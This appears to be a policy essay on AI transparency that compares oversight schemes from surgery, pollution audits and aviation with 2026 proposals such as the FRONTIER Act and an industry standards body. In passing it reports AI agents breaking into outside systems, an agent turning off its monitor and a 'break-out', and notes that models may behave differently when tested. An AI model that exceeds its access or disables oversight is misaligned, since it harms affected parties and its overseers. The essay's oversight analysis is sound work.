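### Surgeons who could choose their patients

Heart surgery shows how providers might pursue better grades at their patients' expense. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass operations, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of illness that no database records.

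Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. She can expect 2.8 deaths in 100 operations. If she turns away half the high-risk patients, she can expect 1.8 deaths in 90 operations, and her death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. But if 20% of the ten she refused die without surgery, total deaths rise from 2.8 to 3.8. Risk adjustment removes the reward for refusing high-risk patients only if the state can tell which patients are high-risk.

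*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened by comparing elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. It looked at bypass patients and also at everyone admitted with a heart attack, because surgeons can't choose who has one. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would suggest, judging by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart-attack patients showed no such shift towards better health.

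Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run. Bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was probably good for them. Overall, though, hospital spending rose by around 4% and readmissions for heart failure by about half a percentage point. There was weaker evidence that deaths also rose.

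Earlier studies in New York had found large improvements in care. Most counted only patients who had surgery, so they would have missed anyone a surgeon refused. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

The evidence from Pennsylvania is less clear. In *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients*, Chen and Meinecke (2012) examined the early 1990s, when the state's surgeons knew they would be graded but patients couldn't yet see the grades. The report cards lowered the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points, and they interpret this as evidence of neither better surgery nor patient selection. Selection may have been mostly a New York problem, or it may have started once the public could read the results.

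An AI developer has more room for this than a surgeon, because it can choose which tests to report and can keep a worrying model for internal use. The best protection is to count everyone at risk, as Dranove and colleagues did. For AI, that means asking about every model in use, including internal ones, and about every test run. Anthropic did part of this when it reported the number of runs it had searched for break-ins.

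### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtiest factories to commission pollution audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

The system barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 at a textile factory, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of the plants broke the limit on particulates, but that standard audits led to citations for only 7%.

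The regulator let economists redesign the audit system for a two-year trial. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Old rules | New rules | Current practice in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment | The developer chooses |
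| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees | Some evaluators refuse payment; developers pay others |
| Checking | Very little | A second team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced | No routine repetition |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | None |

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new rules cut such false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the auditors' incentives mattered more than their character.

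The plants then polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, such as ordering a utility to cut off a plant's electricity.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, however much it pays, and assigning auditors at random won't help if the fee doesn't cover the work.

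Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and repeat checks across the state in 2015. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the trial, credits this partly to unusual local conditions, since the regulator had helped run the study and even the factories agreed that the old audits didn't work. India's 2025 national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

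The Gujarat audit trial is probably the most useful precedent for AI evaluators, who depend on developers for access even when they take no money. Rules on rotation and conflicts of interest resemble the safeguards that had already failed in Gujarat. Random assignment would be hard to copy, because 42 audit firms worked in the trial's first year, whereas AI has only a handful of qualified evaluators. Repeat checks look easier. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests, provided the developer gave both the same access and didn't know which tests to expect.

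### Confidential reports and public investigations in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the scheme. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976.

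A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from the report and return a dated slip to the pilot as proof of the report.

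The system has received about two million reports. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons, and puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database. Nobody can tell from the database how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. No trial has measured how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved.

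Other developers can learn much less from California's confidential filings, which don't have to state a cause and which the state can't use to warn them. Copying pilots' immunity would also be difficult. The FAA can protect pilots because it is the one they fear, but an AI engineer mostly fears her employer, so a regulator's promise not to fine her would give her very little protection. Immunity from fines might make companies more candid, but removing their names would do little to hide their identities in such a small industry.

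The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious airline accidents and doesn't need the airline's permission to do so. It can demand records and testimony and take control of the wreckage. The manufacturer and the airline usually supply technical experts, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes its findings, with much of the evidence. It keeps some material private. For example, the law forbids it to release cockpit voice recordings, though it publishes relevant parts of the transcripts.

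The National Transportation Safety Board makes recommendations that the FAA has to answer publicly, but the board can't fine anyone or change a rule. Courts can't admit its conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI set the scope and could redact the outside investigators' report.

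Aviation needs both a body that collects voluntary reports and a board that investigates crashes. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain may be the only person who knows about it, so investigators depend on her to report it. After a crash, the people who know most may have strong reasons to stay silent, so the board needs legal powers to get the facts.

### Published emissions and real emissions

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Congress made American factories disclose their toxic releases. The Toxics Release Inventory names each plant and lists how much of each chemical it released into air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in 1989.

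In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals the inventory originally covered fell by about 45%.

Researchers still disagree about how much of that fall was real. Plants are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a change in the estimation method can reduce the reported figure without reducing the pollution. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. The readings did not always show the large drops that plants reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful.

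Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. A plant that uses a listed chemical without making or processing it generally has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose it uses 10,500 pounds and releases 1,000, then cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases to 940. Its releases have fallen by 60 pounds, but because the plant no longer has to report, the inventory total falls by 1,000. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that such effects could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts.

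Emissions probably did fall, though by less than companies reported. For AI, the inventory shows how much a regulator can achieve by naming companies and publishing comparable numbers. California's anonymised yearly totals will do neither. The inventory also shows why someone other than the companies has to take measurements. California's incident definitions have thresholds too, so reported incidents could fall only because more of them stayed just below those thresholds.

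Disclosure can also work by prompting officials to act. Maharashtra, another Indian state, began publishing star ratings of large factories' emissions in 2017. J-PAL reports that in the pilot, plants with a public rating were more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator.

### Where the parallels fail for AI

Economists could measure these effects because they had thousands of restaurants or hundreds of factories to compare. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, which all face much the same news, laws and competitors. If they all improve after a new edition, there is no similar group of ungraded companies to show whether they would have improved anyway. Careful researchers drew the wrong conclusion because of the salmonella outbreak, even though they had a comparison group.

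The worst AI outcomes are also too rare for their frequency to show whether disclosure works. If each of the nine companies had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of five years without one would be 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40%. If better disclosure halved each company's risk to 1%, that chance would rise to about 64%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that disclosure had worked. Near misses are more common and so more useful, but even the number of frequent events can vary too much to reveal an improvement. Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much that a 20% fall would have been hard to detect in their Seattle trial.

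The Gujarat trial also depended on being able to measure the same thing twice. A second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, typically about ten days later. AI has no agreed unit of safety, and two competent evaluators may get different results because they prompted the model differently. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Paying evaluators for accuracy would require a standard of accuracy that doesn't yet exist.

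AI changes faster than most of these schemes can respond. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for thirty years, so a lesson from one near miss can protect passengers for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a report about a particular model may be out of date before the public reads it. Lessons about monitoring, access rights and who can stop a test should last longer.

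Of these mechanisms, customer pressure transfers least well to AI. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects herself. But agents in OpenAI's own research and tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and the Australian government, and neither could have prevented this by buying a different chatbot. Customers may even prefer a more capable model if most of the danger falls on other people.

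People who live near a factory are in a similar position, so the pollution cases are a better guide than the restaurant cases. They benefit from disclosure when it prompts someone with power over the factory to act, such as an investor, a court or a regulator. In Gujarat, sending accurate audits to the regulator was enough to make the plants cut their emissions, because the regulator could shut them down.

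## Proposals for a standing disclosure body

No regulator in the United States or Britain has the kind of power over frontier developers that Gujarat's regulator had over factories, and most outside evaluators still work on terms the companies accept. In 2026, legislators and developers proposed several permanent bodies that could change this.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of the three leading developers each favour a different kind of body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA that could block a model's release from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which polices American brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies and use access to markets and frontier models to make them comply.

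Four designs are detailed enough to compare. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license private organisations to check the largest developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body. Under the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, each company works with its own outside auditor. A committee of British MPs wants a new regulator.

| | FRONTIER Act | Industry body | White House Accord | British regulator |
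|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The developer, from organisations the Commerce Department has licensed | The founding companies | Each company | The government, under a new law |
| Who pays | Presumably the developer | Mostly industry | Presumably each company | Taxpayers or a levy, presumably |
| What it may demand | Records, staff and systems it reasonably needs | Models before release, at first only from volunteers | Whatever the company agrees to | Independent verification of safety claims |
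| What the public must get | A summary and a redacted report at least twice a year | Nothing compulsory in Hassabis's plan | Nothing | No publication duty among its listed powers |
| If a company refuses | Up to $1 million a day | Not settled | No penalty | The regulator could pause training or block a release |

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill has three sponsors from each party and was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan.

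The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives heavier duties to bigger developers. A large developer, defined as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. A very large developer, which has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. Without this second check, a company could pass every audit by promising very little in its framework.

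The verifier has to accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, which is an expected loss of $100 billion, but fails at 3%, where the expected loss is $300 billion. Nobody can reliably tell those two risks apart, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model. The standard also sets no upper limit on risk, provided the benefits are large enough.

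Commerce would license only verifiers that had adequate methods and had shown they were independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke a licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This exception is the bill's best protection against leniency, because a verifier that reports faults in writing is less likely to lose its licence.

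Verifiers would have much better access than most evaluators get now. They could ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover internal use as well as released models. Their reports would have to describe any material limit on what they could see.

#### What the public would read

The verifier would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each removal. If the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was excessive, Commerce would have to review it. Journalists would have no right to such a review, and the reports in Commerce's files would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

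The publication rules have a serious gap. A verifier that no longer stands by an earlier approval must tell Commerce and the developer within seven days, but the developer has to publish only the regular reports. If a verifier withdrew its approval the day after a favourable report, the public might not find out for seven months (six until the next report and one until the developer had to publish it).

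The bill would cover more incidents than California's law does. It counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so Northmoor would probably have to report its June break-out within 72 hours. But the Department of Commerce would keep the report confidential and give Congress anonymised yearly totals, starting in January 2028.

#### What happens if a company refuses

A developer that denied access or failed to publish a report would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That annual maximum is about 22% of average annual revenue for a company that had just passed the $5 billion threshold, and 0.7% for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

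The penalty clause doesn't list ignoring a verifier's recommendations, although Commerce could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this kind of licensed verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier.

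The scheme would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. If it issued the first licence three months later, the largest developers would have until September 2028 to retain a verifier. The first report might not arrive until March 2029, and might not be public until the end of April.

#### Who supports it

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it doesn't write technical standards into law. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

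In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep the material behind each report for five years, but this helps a later investigator only if people recorded important decisions when they made them.

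### The body the developers are planning

The industry's plan began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay Hassabis published in July 2026. It proposes a body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that the brokerage industry funds and the SEC supervises. The AI body would have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, and developers would at first volunteer them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

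Hassabis's essay has little on disclosure. Developers would be "encouraged" to publish model cards with technical details. FINRA itself gives the public much more information, since anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history in its free BrokerCheck database. An AI body could run a similar register of incidents and failed tests, but Hassabis doesn't propose one.

*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies reportedly plan instead to launch an authority without government oversight by early 2027. It would set standards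 for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

Nobody has explained how the Standards Authority would enforce its standards. FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. Without a similar law, a developer could leave the authority and keep selling its models. Meta, one of the biggest developers, might never join. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* mentions a report that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

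Even a voluntary body could let outsiders compare developers' incident reports for the first time, if its members used one definition and one form and published their reports. Altman has called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The authority's incident standard will show whether he meant reporting to the public or only to other members.

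### Four layers of control and no duty to publish

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
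2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord promises that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but the reports go only to the board, and none of the layers gives the public anything to read. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could meet the third commitment with either a review at the lowest assurance level or months of embedded work.

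*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach, though the signatories could largely solve this problem by publishing each auditor's name, the scope of the work and the conclusion. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may make sense later.

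The White House also runs a scheme that discloses even less. Developers can voluntarily submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release, but Scripps News reports that neither the eligibility rules nor the review process is public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework behind the scheme.

### The regulator British MPs want

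The UK's AI Security Institute has technical expertise but no legal power over developers, so it can test only the models they agree to share. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called for Parliament to change this. The committee heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but it also heard that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

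Three of the ten gaps the House of Commons select committee identified concern disclosure directly. Nobody has statutory powers to access models, and developers don't have to get their safety claims independently verified or to report incidents and near misses. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator to enforce it, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training, stop a release or suspend a service.

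The committee would keep the regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. Developers may tell the institute more if it can't stop their training runs, as with NASA and the FAA in American aviation.

Including near misses is an advance on California's law. Such a rule could catch events like Northmoor's first incident, in which an agent turned off its monitor and did no known harm. However, the summarised recommendations cover what companies must tell the authorities and leave open how much the authorities would tell the public. A British regulator would also have more power over a release in Britain than over a training run in California.

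Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already proposed a different body in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress. The single oversight body it proposes would supervise AI companies generally, set transparency requirements and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Ministers don't have to accept either committee's advice.

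### Who should pay

Client fees are the simplest way to fund a disclosure body, and probably the worst if the client also chooses who checks it. The Gujarat trial showed how badly that arrangement can fail. The FRONTIER Act bars the annual auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the result. Commerce would also write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. None of this stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. A verifier with two clients that paid equal fees would lose half its fee income if one left.

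If all developers fund the body through a shared levy, their payments don't depend on its verdicts. Suppose the body needs $100 million a year and covers four companies with annual revenues of $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. If they pay in proportion to revenue, each pays 0.1%, but the largest supplies half the budget. Equal shares of $25 million would be 0.05% of the largest company's revenue and 0.5% of the smallest's.

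The levy would have to be compulsory, or the largest company could threaten to stop paying. Even then, a body funded by a share of industry revenue has an interest in the industry's growth. Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes might coordinate a slowdown, which could cut its income. Fixing the budget several years ahead would reduce this problem.

Donations let evaluators work without developers' money, and METR has shown that an evaluator can raise a lot this way. But some donors made their money in AI or have invested in it. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. That doesn't show any influence on the institute's grades, which outside reviewers assign, but a company that ranks below Anthropic could reasonably raise the connection as a concern. Donors can also lose interest, so donations are a poor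 basis for a body that has to last for decades.

Funding the body from taxes would avoid both of these conflicts but create a political one. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports £120 million for the AI Security Institute, within a package of more than £600 million that also supports British AI companies. A minister who has promised growth from AI may not welcome a damaging report about a company building data centres in Britain. A later government could also cut the body's budget, or use its access for intelligence work and keep the findings secret.

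The best of these options is probably a compulsory levy that a regulator collects and uses to pay verifiers at a fixed rate. The regulator would also choose which verifier reviews each developer. The FRONTIER Act already has Commerce collect registration fees from large developers, so this would need only a moderate change to the bill.

### Subpoenas to critics

Watchdogs also need money for lawyers. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring.

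One subpoena went to Encode, which was campaigning for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served it at his home at dinnertime, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Another went to The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the group. The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

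Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring and that Encode had filed a brief in his support. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Both Encode and The Midas Project said Musk wasn't funding them.

OpenAI could legitimately ask about Musk's money in a lawsuit against Musk, but it is much harder to see why it needed a campaigner's messages to legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group can't easily absorb the legal costs, and former employees may hesitate to talk to a watchdog if their messages could end up with the company's lawyers.

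The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most claims over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That immunity wouldn't stop a developer from suing over a leaked secret or an unflattering report, and it wouldn't cover unlicensed scorekeepers and campaigners. A standing body would therefore need a legal defence fund, insurance and a rule protecting its sources.

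### The case against a new body

Companies have objected to the cost. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that the industry resisted the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft of the legislation. The FRONTIER Act limits the expense by reserving continuous verification for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier.

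Delay may be a bigger problem than fees. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse fears that too few verifiers will qualify and that developers will have to queue for them. The bill lets verifiers subcontract to specialists and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report yearly on whether there are enough verifiers. Neither measure trains new experts, who are already scarce.

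A shortage of experts also makes capture more likely, because the people who understand frontier models have mostly worked for the developers or may hope to. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. To guard against capture, Hassabis proposes an independent board and, eventually, secret tests written without the developers' help. Until those exist, the developers would help write the tests for their own models. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, but the planned Standards Authority has no outside supervisor with a similar power.

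The hardest objection to answer is that approval could give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A licensed verifier's approval would carry more authority than a METR review while relying on the same immature science. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers must describe their methods and limits, and they lose their licences if their methods become obsolete. Those are good rules, but a busy reader will remember that the model passed and forget the limits. Publishing an assurance level and an expiry date with every approval would help.

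Antitrust law is a particular problem for the industry body. Competitors that agree to delay their products can break the law even if they mean well, and Hassabis doesn't discuss this in his essay. Government supervision can reduce this risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to review them. The Standards Authority will probably lack this protection if it launches without federal oversight. The authority would be safer setting rules on testing and publication than coordinating release dates.

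A new body could also duplicate the reporting duties in California, the EU and New York. The FRONTIER Act would override some state law and let state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports and sue over violations. Developers would still have to report separately to the EU. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found many regulators and nobody coordinating them. If Britain accepted both committees' proposals, developers would have to deal with two new bodies as well as the AI Security Institute.
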